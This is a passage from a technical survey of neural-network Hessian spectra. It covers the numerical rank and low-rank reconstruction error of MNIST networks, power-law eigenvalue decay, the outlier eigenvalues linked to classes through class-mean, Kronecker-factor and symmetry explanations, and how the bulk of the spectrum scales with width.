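The networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Singh and colleagues used 200 images, which they shrank to 64 pixels for a network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons and to 49 pixels for one with layers of 50, 40 and 30. They tried ReLU, hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and exponential linear (ELU) hidden units. Tanh is a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. ELU leaves a positive input z unchanged and turns a negative one into eᶻ − 1.

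For each network they computed the full matrix, rebuilt it from a growing number of top eigenvectors, and plotted the relative error, which starts at 100% with none. H, H_o and H_f each have their own curve. Vertical lines mark the rank that the linear formula predicts and the rank measured at machine precision. With squared error, and if the images span all the pixel directions, the formulas give these cut-offs:

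| Hidden widths | Parameters | H | H_o | H_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20 | 2,720 | 1,440 (53%) | 640 (24%) | 900 (33%) |
| 50, 40, 30 | 5,950 | 2,590 (44%) | 490 (8%) | 2,200 (37%) |

The 0.002% error is for H in the ReLU network with layers of 30 and 20. Singh and colleagues also describe the cut-off as excellent for the other two units and for the larger network.

The paper doesn't specify which norm the 0.002% error uses. The guide to its published code, *hessian rank*, lists scripts that plot rank against sample size, width and depth, but none for reconstruction error. The choice makes little difference here, because the Frobenius error is under half a percent whether the figure is a spectral-norm error or a squared Frobenius ratio. In the first case, each of the 1,280 dropped eigenvalues is at most 0.00002 times the largest one, so the Frobenius error is at most √1,280 times 0.002%,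 or about 0.07%. In the second, the Frobenius error is the square root of the reported figure, or about 0.45%.

### Half of the eigenvectors is not a few

An approximation with 1,440 eigenvectors saves no memory in this network. The eigenvectors contain 3.9 million numbers, while the Hessian has only 3.7 million distinct entries because it is symmetric.

The error at the cut-off also gives little information about the error with fewer eigenvectors. If the 1,440 eigenvalues were all equal and the rest negligible, ten eigenvectors would leave a Frobenius error of 99.7%, and a hundred would leave 96%. If instead ten eigenvalues were 1 and the other 1,430 were 0.001, ten eigenvectors would leave an error of 1.2%. Both spectra have a negligible error at 1,440, so the 0.002% error is consistent with both.

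The experiment does support Singh and colleagues' claim that the linear formula gives a good numerical rank for small non-linear networks. They suggest that methods that estimate the Hessian during training could use this rank as a guide, but for a large network that would still mean far too many eigenvectors to store.

### Why the small eigenvalues are not zero

In a linear network, multiplying one layer's weights by an invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse leaves every output unchanged. Most of the flat directions come from such changes to the weights. A non-linear unit between the two layers stops nearly all of these matrices from cancelling with their inverses.

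In a ReLU network, rescaling single neurons is the only freedom left to change the weights without changing the outputs. The network with 50 hidden neurons therefore has at least 50 such directions, compared with 2,080 in a linear network of the same shape. Singh and colleagues found in experiments that the rank of H_o in deeper ReLU networks stays within the bound that this rescaling implies. For the 50-neuron network, that bound is 2,670 out of 2,720. Tanh and ELU networks don't have the rescaling freedom either.

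Suppose the two-weight network f(x) = a·tanh(bx), with a = b = 1, perfectly fits two training inputs, 0.1 and 0.3, under squared error. Without the tanh, the Hessian's eigenvalues would be 0.1 and 0. The second would be zero because a small decrease in b can cancel the effect of a small increase in a. With the tanh, the eigenvalues are 0.09 and 0.000006, because the two changes no longer cancel exactly at both inputs. The second eigenvalue is still tiny because tanh is almost a straight line near zero.

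With inputs of 1 and 3, where tanh bends strongly, the eigenvalues are 0.83 and 0.047. The second is about 6% of the first, which is hard to dismiss as noise. So the extra eigenvalues of a non-linear unit are not always negligible.

ReLU has no nearly straight region around zero, so its small eigenvalues need a different explanation. For any one input, a ReLU network acts as a linear network made up of the active neurons. Different inputs activate different neurons, giving linear networks with different flat directions. Few of these directions stay exactly flat when averaged over many inputs. This explains why the eigenvalues are not zero, but not why they are so small, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theory of the non-linear case.

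In the tanh network with the smaller inputs, the numerical rank is 1 at a threshold of 0.001 and 2 at a threshold of 0.000001. Because a lower threshold also counts smaller eigenvalues, the rank measured at machine precision in the reconstruction plots is higher than the linear prediction, even though the additional eigenvectors contribute almost nothing.

### A gap or a power law

Numerical rank is most informative when the spectrum has a clear gap, because every threshold inside the gap gives the same count. A power-law spectrum has no such gap. Its i-th eigenvalue is λ₁/iˢ, where the exponent s sets how fast the eigenvalues fall. With s = 1, the numerical rank is 100 at a threshold of 1% of the largest eigenvalue, 1,000 at 0.1% and 10,000 at 0.01%, so it depends more on the threshold than on the network.

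Evidence suggests that trained networks are closer to this second case. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie et al., 2022) plots up to 6,000 of the largest eigenvalues against their rank on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. The fitted exponents were about 1.0 to 1.2, and roughly ten outliers lay off the line. The fit failed for networks with random initial weights and for networks trained with large batches (many examples per update), so the power law depends on how a network is trained, not just on its architecture.

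Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report power-law spectra in convolutional networks and large language models. They also found that the power-law structure of a language model's Hessian predicted during training how well the model would generalise, while the usual measures of sharpness were almost useless for this. Xie is an author of both papers, so the second extends the finding to more networks but is not an independent replication.

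Xie and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on about 1,000 eigenvalues. The test measures the largest difference between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions and rejects the power law if this difference exceeds a critical value. The paper states this rule backwards in its text but applies it correctly in its tables. For 1,000 independent values, the critical value at the usual 5% level is about 0.043.

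Passing this test is only limited evidence for the fitted curve. Eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent draws, and fitting the exponent to the same eigenvalues makes the test easier to pass. A pass also doesn't rule out other curves that look similar over the same range.

The test is also least sensitive to the eigenvalues that matter most for the error of a low-rank reconstruction. Ten eigenvalues out of 1,000 can change the test's distance by at most 0.01, wherever they lie, but if the eigenvalues fall as 1/i, the first ten account for 94% of the squared Frobenius norm. Xie and colleagues found these top eigenvalues off the line.

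### The error when eigenvalues fall as 1/i

The case s = 1 is worth working out, since it is simple and close to the fitted exponents. The squares of the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to π²/6, or about 1.64. The squares beyond the k-th add up to about 1/k. The relative Frobenius error is therefore

‖H − H_k‖ / ‖H‖ ≈ √(6 / (π²k)) ≈ 0.78/√k

Halving the error takes four times as many eigenvectors. The trace behaves differently because the sum of 1/i up to k is about ln k + 0.58, which keeps growing. For a network with a million parameters, the three measures are as follows.

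| Eigenvectors kept | Frobenius error | Spectral-norm error | Share of trace captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 9.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.01% | 68% |

Reducing the Frobenius error to 1% requires about 6,000 eigenvectors, a small fraction of a million but still many to compute and store.

The reconstruction error depends considerably on the exponent s. At s = 1.2, the upper end of the fitted range, the Frobenius error is 14% with ten eigenvectors, 2.9% with a hundred and 0.6% with a thousand. Ten eigenvectors capture 47% of the trace at this exponent.

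Outliers above the power-law line would also reduce the error. If the ten largest eigenvalues were five times as large as the 1/i law implies, ten eigenvectors would leave a Frobenius error of 5% instead of 24% and would capture 56% of the trace. A spectrum can therefore follow a power law and still have a few outliers, and how well a few eigenvectors approximate the Hessian depends mainly on how much larger those outliers are than the other eigenvalues.

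The far end of the spectrum, which nobody has tested, hardly affects the Frobenius figures. If the 1/i law held for the first 1,000 eigenvalues and all the others were zero, the error at k = 10 would still be 24%, but the top 10 eigenvalues' share of the trace would rise from 20% to 39%. If the law held throughout for a network with a billion parameters, the error would again be 24%, but the share would fall to 14%.

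The same limit applies to measurements on very large models. *HessFormer* (2025) presents software that estimates hundreds of leading Hessian eigenvalues of DeepSeek-LLM-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. If that model's eigenvalues fell as 1/i, the first 500 eigenvectors would leave a Frobenius error of only 3.5% but capture just 27% of the trace.

The distribution of words may be one source of a 1/i decline in language models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) studied the output Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in a model's final internal state alter its next-word probabilities. For cross-entropy, this matrix has the same form as H_o, but the derivatives are taken with respect to that state instead of the parameters. Its eigenvalues fell roughly as 1/i between the 2nd and the 80th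 in models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

For each model, the exponent closely followed that of a list of values, one for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. Each value is the token's probability times the squared distance of its output vector from the average. The large eigenvalues come from a few probable tokens with distinctive vectors, and the small ones come from the many improbable tokens. It is unclear whether the parameter Hessian has the same pattern, because it also involves the derivatives of every layer and an average over many contexts.

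The Hessian eigenvalues of the small networks studied by Singh and colleagues cannot follow the 1/i law across the whole spectrum. With 2,720 parameters, that law would leave a Frobenius error of 1.4% at 1,440 eigenvectors, about 700 times the reported 0.002% if that figure is a Frobenius error. A single power law would need an exponent of about 1.9 to match the reported figure. The two findings can both be true, because Xie and colleagues tested only the leading eigenvalues, and a spectrum can follow a power law at the top and drop steeply further down. The linear formula also describes networks at initialisation, where Xie and colleagues found no power law.

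### How training changes the curve

As training shrinks H_f, the reconstruction error improves much earlier than the rank. In the linear network with 2,720 parameters, H_o has rank 640, so it is itself a rank-640 approximation of H, and its error is H − H_o = H_f. The best approximation of that rank can do no worse:

‖H − H₆₄₀‖ / ‖H‖ ≤ ‖H_f‖ / ‖H‖

Once H_f is 1% of H in size, 640 eigenvectors are enough for a 1% error, even though the exact rank is still 1,440. In a non-linear network, H_o also has small eigenvalues beyond the 640th, which add to the error.

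In the network f = ab, the reconstruction error falls gradually as the residual r shrinks. At a = b = 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 + r and −r. Keeping only the top eigenvector gives a relative Frobenius error of 32% when r is 1, 4.8% when r is 0.1 and 0.5% when r is 0.01. The Hessian's rank is 2 in all three cases and falls to 1 only when r reaches 0.

Singh and colleagues tracked the rank of H while training a ReLU network with hidden layers of 25, 20 and 15 neurons for 2,000 passes over a set of digit images, each reduced to 25 pixels. The weight matrices kept their full rank. The rank of H fell once the training error was very small, as the contribution of H_f went to zero. The same happened in the linear network with the same hidden widths, where the rank calculated from the formulas falls from 1,200 to 300, out of 1,700 parameters.

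Changes in the weights could also have lowered the rank of H_f. To check, Singh and colleagues recalculated the rank during training with Ω held fixed, where Ω is the average product of residual and input. In the linear network the rank did not change, so the vanishing residuals explain the whole drop. In the ReLU network they explain most of it. If a network never fit its data closely, H_f would remain, and the curve for H would not converge to the curve for H_o.

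### When the weights provably keep their rank

The proof that weight matrices keep their rank covers a much narrower case than these experiments. It concerns linear networks under squared error and continuous gradient descent, and it makes three assumptions:

- The inputs in each class average to zero.
- The initial weights are balanced, meaning that W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} = W_kW_kᵀ for every pair of neighbouring layers.
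- All the weight matrices are square and of the same size, so the input, the output and every hidden layer have equal width.

Under these conditions, the determinant of each weight matrix at time t equals its initial value times an exponential. An exponential is never zero, so a matrix that starts with full rank keeps full rank at any finite time.

The lemma's assumption that every class has a mean input of zero is strong, because it leaves a linear network with nothing to learn. Such a network learns from the labels only through the average product of target and input, which is zero under this assumption. The best output it can give is zero for every image, and training moves its weights towards that solution. The determinants shrink towards zero without reaching it. Singh and colleagues note that the classes are easy to centre before training and that their experiments did not need this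 step, so the evidence for ordinary tasks comes from the experiments and not from the proof.

The lemma is also about exact rank. A weight matrix whose determinant shrinks towards zero keeps its exact rank at every finite time, but its numerical rank falls once one of its singular values drops below the threshold.

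## Why a few eigenvalues stand out: classes, class means and symmetry

In classification networks, the number of outliers in the Hessian's spectrum is often close to the number of classes. The usual explanation is that examples of the same class have similar gradients, which add up to a few strong directions. This explains much of what researchers observe in classifiers, but outliers also appear at random initialisation, where labels play no part, and in tasks without classes.

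### Counting outliers in clustered data

Sagun and colleagues tested the link between classes and outliers with artificial data. They drew inputs with 100 coordinates from K Gaussian clusters, one for each class, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons and K outputs. K was 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, so the networks had between 4,022 and 5,510 parameters, few enough to compute the Hessian exactly. If the examples in a cluster are nearly alike, so are their gradients, and H_o should have about K large eigenvalues however many examples there are. They report in the main text that the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap was exactly K.

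The appendix gives a less tidy picture. It covers 19 runs, which differ in the training method, the hidden units and the spread of the clusters, and it counts the outliers in three ways. The gap rule cuts the sorted list of eigenvalues at the largest difference between neighbours, and the ratio rule cuts it at the largest quotient. The elbow rule uses a threshold that the researchers chose by looking for a bend in the plot. These are five of the runs, where GD is gradient descent on the full dataset and SGD is the stochastic version, which uses a random sample at each step:

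| Run | Clusters | Gap rule | Ratio rule | Elbow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD, ReLU | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| GD, ReLU | 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| SGD, ReLU | 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| SGD, ReLU | 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |
| GD, tanh | 10 | 2 | 4 | none given |

Across the 19 runs, the gap rule gives exactly K in 7, the ratio rule in none, and the elbow rule in 6 of the 15 for which the appendix has a count. Allowing an error of one raises these figures to 12, 8 and 13. The gap rule is far off when the outliers are widely spaced, because the largest gap can then lie between two of them. The evidence therefore supports "about K" outliers for ReLU networks, but it is weak for tanh networks, where the gap rule found only two or three outliers with 5, 10 and 20 clusters.

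The experiment also can't show whether the number of outliers depends on the number of clusters or the number of outputs, because the two were always equal. With several outputs, similar gradients within each class don't explain why there are only K outliers. Under cross-entropy, each example can contribute up to K − 1 directions to H_o, so K tight clusters could produce K(K − 1) large eigenvalues. With 50 clusters that would be 2,450, but only about 50 stood out.

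### Splitting the gradients by class

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, explains the difference by sorting gradients twice, by the true class of the example and by a candidate class that it might have had. Let p be the network's predicted probabilities for an example, and let e_c be the list with a 1 for class c and zeros elsewhere. If the label were c, the gradient of the loss would be

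g_c = Jᵀ(p − e_c)

For an image of a cat, there is one such gradient for the label "cat", another for "dog", and so on. Under cross-entropy, the matrix A is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which equals the sum of p_c(p − e_c)(p − e_c)ᵀ over all classes. The Gauss-Newton term is therefore built entirely from these gradients:

H_o = average over examples of Σ_c p_c g_c g_cᵀ

Averaging the gradients over all examples with the same true class and the same candidate class gives K² cross-class means. Averaging the cross-class means over the candidate classes gives K class means, and averaging the class means gives one overall mean. H_o then splits into four pieces, much as a variance splits into between-group and within-group parts.

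| Piece of H_o | Maximum rank | With ten classes | Part of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1 | 1 | Largest outlier |
| Class means, relative to the overall mean | K − 1 | 9 | Other main outliers |
| Cross-class means, relative to their class mean | K(K − 1) | 90 | Smaller outliers |
| Single examples, relative to their cross-class mean | No limit from K | The rest | Bulk |

The limits exist because deviations from an average sum to zero. The K class means, for example, have K deviations, but the others determine any one of them. The smaller outliers may be separate or merge into a mini-bulk, Papyan's term for a small continuous group beside the main one.

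One outlier can be much larger than the others because the class means share a component. Suppose ten class means each have length 1, and every pair has an inner product of 0.3. The sum of their outer products has one eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, in the direction of their average, and nine eigenvalues of 0.7.

For every example, the sum of the gradients g_c weighted by p_c is zero, so class means with these weights would also be zero. Papyan therefore treats the gradient for the true label separately from those for the other candidates, and also assumes that every class has the same number of examples.

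### Removing one piece at a time

To test the explanation, Papyan subtracts one component from the matrix and recomputes the spectrum. He reports that subtracting the class means eliminates the main outliers, and subtracting the cross-class means eliminates the mini-bulk.

This is stronger evidence than a matching number of outliers. Subtracting a rank-ten matrix can remove at most ten outliers, and only if the matrix covers their directions. A matrix of the same rank in random directions would leave them almost unchanged. Papyan finds the same pattern in other matrices, including those built from the features (the outputs of a hidden layer), and reports that the patterns from small experiments persist in networks of the size used in practice.

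The knock-out shows where the outliers lie, but it doesn't explain why training makes the class means so large compared with the spread around them. Part of the reason may be that examples of a class become more alike as they pass through the layers. Papyan finds that, with depth, the class means of the features gradually separate from the variation within classes and become closer to orthogonal.

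### A model with free features

The unconstrained-features model takes this tendency to its limit. It replaces all the layers before the last with a free list of h features for each training example, so the network's output is WF, where W is the K-by-h matrix of final weights and F is the h-by-N matrix of features. Arjevani analyses a version without biases under squared error. At a perfect fit, the curvature of the loss along a change (ΔW, ΔF) is

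(2/N) ‖ΔW F + W ΔF‖²

with the Frobenius norm. The non-zero eigenvalues follow from this expression. Each is 2/N times the sum of one eigenvalue of WWᵀ and one of FᵀF. If all examples of a class have the same features, FᵀF has only K non-zero eigenvalues. There are then K² larger sums, in which both parts are positive, and K(N − K) smaller ones, in which only the part from WWᵀ is.

With ten classes, 100 examples per class and 64 features, the model has 64,640 parameters. Its Hessian has 100 larger eigenvalues, 9,900 smaller ones and 54,640 zeros. If W and F have equal non-zero singular values, the larger eigenvalues are only twice the smaller ones, so the model explains the groups but not necessarily a wide gap between them. The smaller eigenvalues also depend on changing each example's features independently, which a real network can't do freely.

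Squared error treats all K² class directions alike, but cross-entropy separates K of them from the rest. A calculation for the final weights alone shows this. Suppose there are ten classes, and the network gives every example a 99% probability of its true class and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other nine. The matrix A then has one eigenvalue of 0.011, for the true class against all the others, and eight of 0.0011, for differences among the wrong classes. If the feature vectors of the ten classes are orthogonal and equally long, the Hessian of the final weights has ten large eigenvalues and 80 that are about a tenth as large.

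In this model, keeping the top ten eigenvectors leaves a Frobenius error of 27%, and keeping all 90 leaves no error. With 100 classes and the same probabilities, keeping the top 100 leaves an error of 10%, because the gap between the large and small eigenvalues grows with the number of classes. Removing the class means of the gradients for wrong labels reduces each large eigenvalue to 1% of its size and leaves the smaller ones unchanged.

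The number of outliers changes if the feature vectors of different classes share a large component. In the extreme case where they are almost parallel, the matrices A of the ten classes add up in the same feature direction. Their average has nine equal eigenvalues and one zero, so there are K − 1 outliers instead of K.

### One layer at a time

ReLU features are never negative, so a large common component is normal. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, build an explanation of the outliers on this fact. They study the part of the Hessian that belongs to the weights of a single layer. For one example with layer input x, this block is exactly

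M ⊗ xxᵀ

where M is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs and ⊗ is the Kronecker product. As in linear networks, this block has no functional term, because the output of a ReLU network is locally linear in the weights of any one layer.

Wu and colleagues approximate the average of the Kronecker product M ⊗ xxᵀ over examples by the Kronecker product of the averages. They call this the decoupling conjecture. The approximation would be exact if M and xxᵀ were statistically independent. The eigenvectors of the approximate block are Kronecker products of an eigenvector of the average M with one of the average xxᵀ, and each eigenvalue is the product of the two corresponding eigenvalues.

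Because the inputs of most layers are non-negative, their mean dominates the average of xxᵀ, so this average is close to rank one. In a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, its largest eigenvalue was on average 12 times the second. In the convolutional layers of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the ratio averaged about 4 and was as low as 1.8, so the rank-one approximation is much rougher. When one input direction dominates, the large eigenvalues of the block are those of the average M, scaled by a constant.

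Wu and colleagues prove that the average M has K − 1 outliers in a simple case: a ReLU network with one hidden layer, random weights, random non-negative inputs and a width that tends to infinity. The proof compares pairs of hidden neurons with single ones. Let W be the output weights and Ā the average of A. An entry of M for two different neurons counts only when both are active, which happens about a quarter of the time, while a diagonal entry counts about half the time. The average is therefore close to

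¼ WᵀĀW + ¼ diag(WᵀĀW)

where diag keeps only the diagonal entries. The two terms have the same trace. The first concentrates it in K − 1 eigenvalues, since Ā has rank K − 1, and the second spreads it over all the hidden neurons. With ten classes and 1,000 neurons, that is nine eigenvalues in one case and 1,000 in the other. In the limit, the K-th eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian becomes negligible compared with the one before it.

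Labels have no effect on this result, because the matrix A depends only on the predictions. At initialisation, the number of outputs is therefore enough to produce outliers, even if the data have no clusters. After training, the labels do matter. Wu and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and found a gap after K − 1 eigenvalues both before and after training. When they assigned the labels at random, the gap was absent at the end of training.

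In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues tested a formula that predicts the top K − 1 directions of M from the weights of the later layers. They compared the predicted and measured spaces by their overlap, which is 1 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. For the first fully connected layer of LeNet5, the overlap was 0.95 with true labels and 0.21 with random ones. The proof covers only initialisation, and they say that how the structure persists through training is a major open problem.

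### What the top eigenvectors look like

The Kronecker form predicts the shape of the eigenvectors as well as their number. An eigenvector of a layer's Hessian has one entry for each weight, so we can arrange its entries in a matrix with the same dimensions as the weight matrix. If the eigenvector is a Kronecker product of two vectors, this matrix has rank one. The first fully connected layer of LeNet5 has 400 inputs and 120 outputs, so an eigenvector has 48,000 entries, but a Kronecker product can be described with only 400 + 120 = 520 numbers.

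Wu and colleagues reshaped each eigenvector into a matrix and divided the matrix's largest singular value by its Frobenius norm, a ratio that is 1 for a rank-one matrix. For the leading eigenvectors in LeNet5, the ratio was usually much larger than 0.5. This is a loose standard, because at 0.5 the best rank-one approximation captures only a quarter of the squared norm, compared with 81% at 0.9.

Networks trained from different random starting points have nearly orthogonal weights, but the top eigenspaces of their layers can still overlap strongly. For the same layer of LeNet5, the overlap between separately trained networks peaks at roughly 0.6 when each space contains 120 eigenvectors, the same as the layer's number of outputs. Two random spaces of that size would overlap by 120/48,000, or 0.0025.

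The structure that two networks share comes from the mean input. The top 120 eigenvectors roughly span the changes that move each neuron's incoming weights along that mean, and the mean inputs of the two networks have a large inner product. Within this space, the individual eigenvectors differ because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary. The overlap therefore grows in proportion to the number of eigenvectors, and would be about 0.05 for the top nine. The output layer is an exception because its neurons correspond to fixed classes, so its overlap is high from the first eigenvector.

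Not every layer follows this pattern. In the digit classifier, the overlap for the second hidden layer peaked at only about 0.012, with nine eigenvectors, and then fell sharply. In that layer, the second eigenvalue of the average xxᵀ was about a tenth of the first, so other input directions entered the top eigenspace early. Batch normalization, which shifts a layer's inputs to have zero mean, removes the dominant direction. It reduced the average ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second in the digit classifier from 12 to 1.16. Wu and colleagues report that layers with such inputs often lack the low-rank structure, so the strength of the outliers depends on design choices unrelated to the number of classes.

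### Outliers above random noise

Random-matrix theory describes how strong a common direction must be to stand out from random variation. It applies here because, for a network with one output, H_o is an average of outer products of gradients, which is the same form as a sample covariance matrix. Even if the true covariance has equal eigenvalues in all directions, the eigenvalues estimated from a finite sample spread into a continuous bulk.

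Sagun and colleagues review a theorem by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché for gradients with variance ℓ in one direction and 1 in all the others. Let α be the number of parameters per example, with α at least 1. As both numbers grow, the largest eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if ℓ exceeds 1 + √α. It then lies near

ℓ (1 + α/(ℓ − 1))

With four parameters per example, the threshold is 3 and the bulk extends up to 9. A direction with variance 2 produces no outlier, while one with variance 10 produces an outlier at about 14.4. A class direction can therefore exist without an outlier, and the outliers that do appear are larger than the true variance.

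In a small single-layer test, Sagun and colleagues found only a continuous bulk of eigenvalues when the data formed one Gaussian cluster, and an additional large outlier when the data formed two. But the theorem assumes independent random entries, and Sagun and colleagues know of no extension to correlated data. Other random-matrix models make assumptions about both terms of the Hessian. Papyan describes one by Pennington and Bahri that assumes one standard random distribution for the eigenvalues of H_o and another for those of the remainder. Such models can reproduce the shape of a spectrum, but they can't explain where the strong directions come from because they assume them.

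### Repeated eigenvalues from symmetry

Arjevani proposes that the groups in the spectrum come from a symmetry that the real network has only approximately. Symmetry forces eigenvalues to repeat. For instance, if a K-by-K Hessian stays the same under every reordering of its parameters, all its diagonal entries equal some number a and all its other entries equal some number b. Its eigenvalues are then a − b, repeated K − 1 times, and a + (K − 1)b, which occurs once. A small change that treats the parameters differently splits the repeated eigenvalue into K − 1 distinct eigenvalues that are close together.

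The method starts with a symmetric reference, a modified version of the network or the data whose Hessian has such repeated eigenvalues, and follows these eigenvalues as the modification is undone. Arjevani's simplest example has two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of two neurons each and two outputs. At the optimum he studies, each neuron in the first layer responds only to the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the coordinates changes neither these responses nor the data distribution. The loss therefore has the same curvature along a change in the first-layer weights as along the same change with its two columns swapped.

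The Hessian has this symmetry even when no reordering or rescaling of the neurons maps the weights to themselves. Without biases in the output layer, the symmetry combines with others to form a group of 16 transformations, some of which do not commute. These force the non-zero eigenvalues into pairs. The network has 16 parameters, and its Hessian has ten zero eigenvalues and three pairs of non-zero ones.

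Adding the two output biases breaks the symmetry. One combination of them raises both outputs equally, so it has no effect on the predicted probabilities and only adds a zero eigenvalue. The other adds a single new dimension, and by Cauchy's interlacing theorem the eigenvalues of the larger matrix must alternate with those of the smaller one. One member of each pair therefore keeps its value, while the other can rise no further than the next higher pair. In the resulting matrix, one pair survives and two pairs split, and the top pair becomes two isolated outliers. These match the two outliers that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun found in their 2016 experiments on this task.

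The clusters overlap, so the network cannot fit every example, and its best expected loss is about 0.19. H_f still vanishes at this optimum because the predicted probabilities are exactly right for every input, which makes the derivatives of the loss average to zero. This is a second way for H_f to vanish, besides a perfect fit, but it applies only to the expected loss.

### From two clusters to K

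For data in K clusters with random centres, Arjevani uses a network with K inputs, two hidden layers of 2K neurons each and no biases. The reference problem replaces the random centres with the closest set of orthogonal ones, so reordering the classes leaves it unchanged. At an explicitly constructed optimum of this problem, only 2K − 1 Hessian eigenvalues stay bounded away from zero as K grows. With 15 clusters, that is 29 eigenvalues for a network of 1,800 parameters. Returning to the random centres splits an eigenvalue that repeats K − 1 times into K − 1 separate outliers, or 14 for 15 clusters.

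The number 2K − 1 therefore counts all the eigenvalues that remain sizeable in the reference, not only the outliers from this one repeated eigenvalue. It is also compatible with Papyan's K(K − 1) smaller outliers, because those can shrink as the number of classes grows, as they do in the model of the final layer.

But the reference isn't always close to the original problem. When K is large, the singular values of a matrix of K random unit-length centres in K dimensions spread from about 0 to 2, while those of an orthogonal matrix are all 1. The change is then about as large as the reference, so general bounds on how far eigenvalues can move don't constrain the final spectrum much. The agreement between the two spectra in Arjevani's plot for 15 clusters is better evidence than the bounds.

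Symmetry can also explain the bulk before training. For a network with two hidden layers of width h and two outputs, Arjevani averages the Hessian over random initial weights. The average has an eigenvalue that repeats at least (h − 1)² times, because reordering the hidden neurons does not change the distribution of the weights. If the squared length of the inputs averages d, this eigenvalue is at most 0.34/h. At a width of 100, at least 9,801 eigenvalues are therefore no larger than 0.0034. A further argument shows that in wide networks, nearly all eigenvalues are close to zero for almost every individual draw of the weights, not just on average. This argument requires no symmetry in the data and no limit on the number of examples.

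### Which objections hold

Arjevani rejects the sample-count bound as an explanation of the bulk and argues that other accounts miss the common cause. Random-matrix models usually describe very large matrices, but the same groups of eigenvalues appear in a network with 18 parameters. Class-based explanations do not cover regression, where the network predicts a number.

His regression example has d inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, a single output and the target max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x_d). The number of outliers grows in proportion to d, even though there are no classes. With ten inputs and hidden layers of ten neurons, the network has 231 parameters. At the optimum, 120 eigenvalues are zero. Because of symmetry, the other 111 can take at most ten different values, provided lengths in parameter space are measured in a way that respects the symmetry.

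The regression example shows that the number of outliers doesn't always equal the number of outputs or classes. The class-mean explanation could still hold for classifiers, because it concerns gradients that fall into groups. In regression, gradients can share strong directions for other reasons, such as the separate contribution of each input coordinate. Papyan's knock-out also applies to trained networks on real images, whereas Arjevani's exact results concern idealised data and optima with explicit formulas.

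For real data, Arjevani relies on approximate symmetry. In a network trained on handwritten digits, he finds that the hidden features of the ten classes become roughly interchangeable. The eigenvalues for the later layers form narrow bands when he measures parameter changes in a way that matches this symmetry, and wider clusters when he uses the ordinary measure. Eigenvalues generally depend on how parameter changes are measured. In the network f = ab with target 1, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, but the largest eigenvalue is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second.

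The class-mean and symmetry explanations partly overlap. In the model of the final layer, the ten large eigenvalues are equal because the ten classes are interchangeable, and they would separate if some classes were harder to recognise than others. The class means identify the directions of the outliers, and symmetry explains why they come in groups of a particular size. Random-matrix theory adds the effect of a limited sample, which can hide a weak class direction in the bulk and exaggerate a strong one.

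## What changes when a network has more parameters

Widening a classifier does not change its number of classes, so if classes cause the outlier eigenvalues, the number of outliers should stay about the same, and in the available experiments on classifiers it does. How well a few top eigenvectors reconstruct the Hessian also depends on the size of the outliers and the combined size of the bulk eigenvalues, which can change separately. The size of the outliers depends on how the weights and the step size scale with width. The bulk gains many eigenvalues, which may or may not shrink fast enough to offset their growing number.

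### How a growing bulk affects the error

Let T be the sum of the squares of the k eigenvalues that the approximation keeps, and B the sum of the squares of those it drops. The relative Frobenius error is then √(B/(T + B)). If the outliers stay fixed, so does T, and the error depends only on B, which equals the number of dropped eigenvalues times their mean square.

The invented network at the start had ten eigenvalues of 10 and 9,990 of 0.01. Suppose a network with a hundred times as many parameters has the same ten outliers and 999,990 bulk eigenvalues. The error at k = 10 can fall, hold or rise, depending on how the size of a bulk eigenvalue changes with the parameter count p:

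| Parameters | Size of a bulk eigenvalue | B | Frobenius error | Share of trace captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.2% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 (shrinks as 1/p) | 0.01 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 (shrinks as 1/√p) | 1 | 3.2% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 (constant) | 100 | 30% | 1% |

The Frobenius error falls as the network grows only if the bulk eigenvalues shrink faster than 1/√p. If they shrink at exactly that rate, the error is the same in both networks, but the top eigenvectors' share of the trace drops from 50% to 9%. Ten eigenvectors that are enough in a small model both to approximate the Hessian in Frobenius norm and to estimate its trace could therefore still be enough for the first in a large model but miss most of the trace. The error depends on B and T only through their ratio, so growing outliers have the same effect as a shrinking bulk.

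### Hidden widths from 10 to 70

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun proposed in 2016 that the bulk reflects how over-parametrized a network is, while the outliers reflect the data. To test this, Sagun and colleagues trained four fully connected networks, with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden neurons, on the same 1,000 MNIST digits. They used the same step size and number of training steps for each network. They computed each Hessian exactly and plotted its 120 largest eigenvalues. The four curves had nearly the same shape at the upper end, so the number and size of the outliers changed little.

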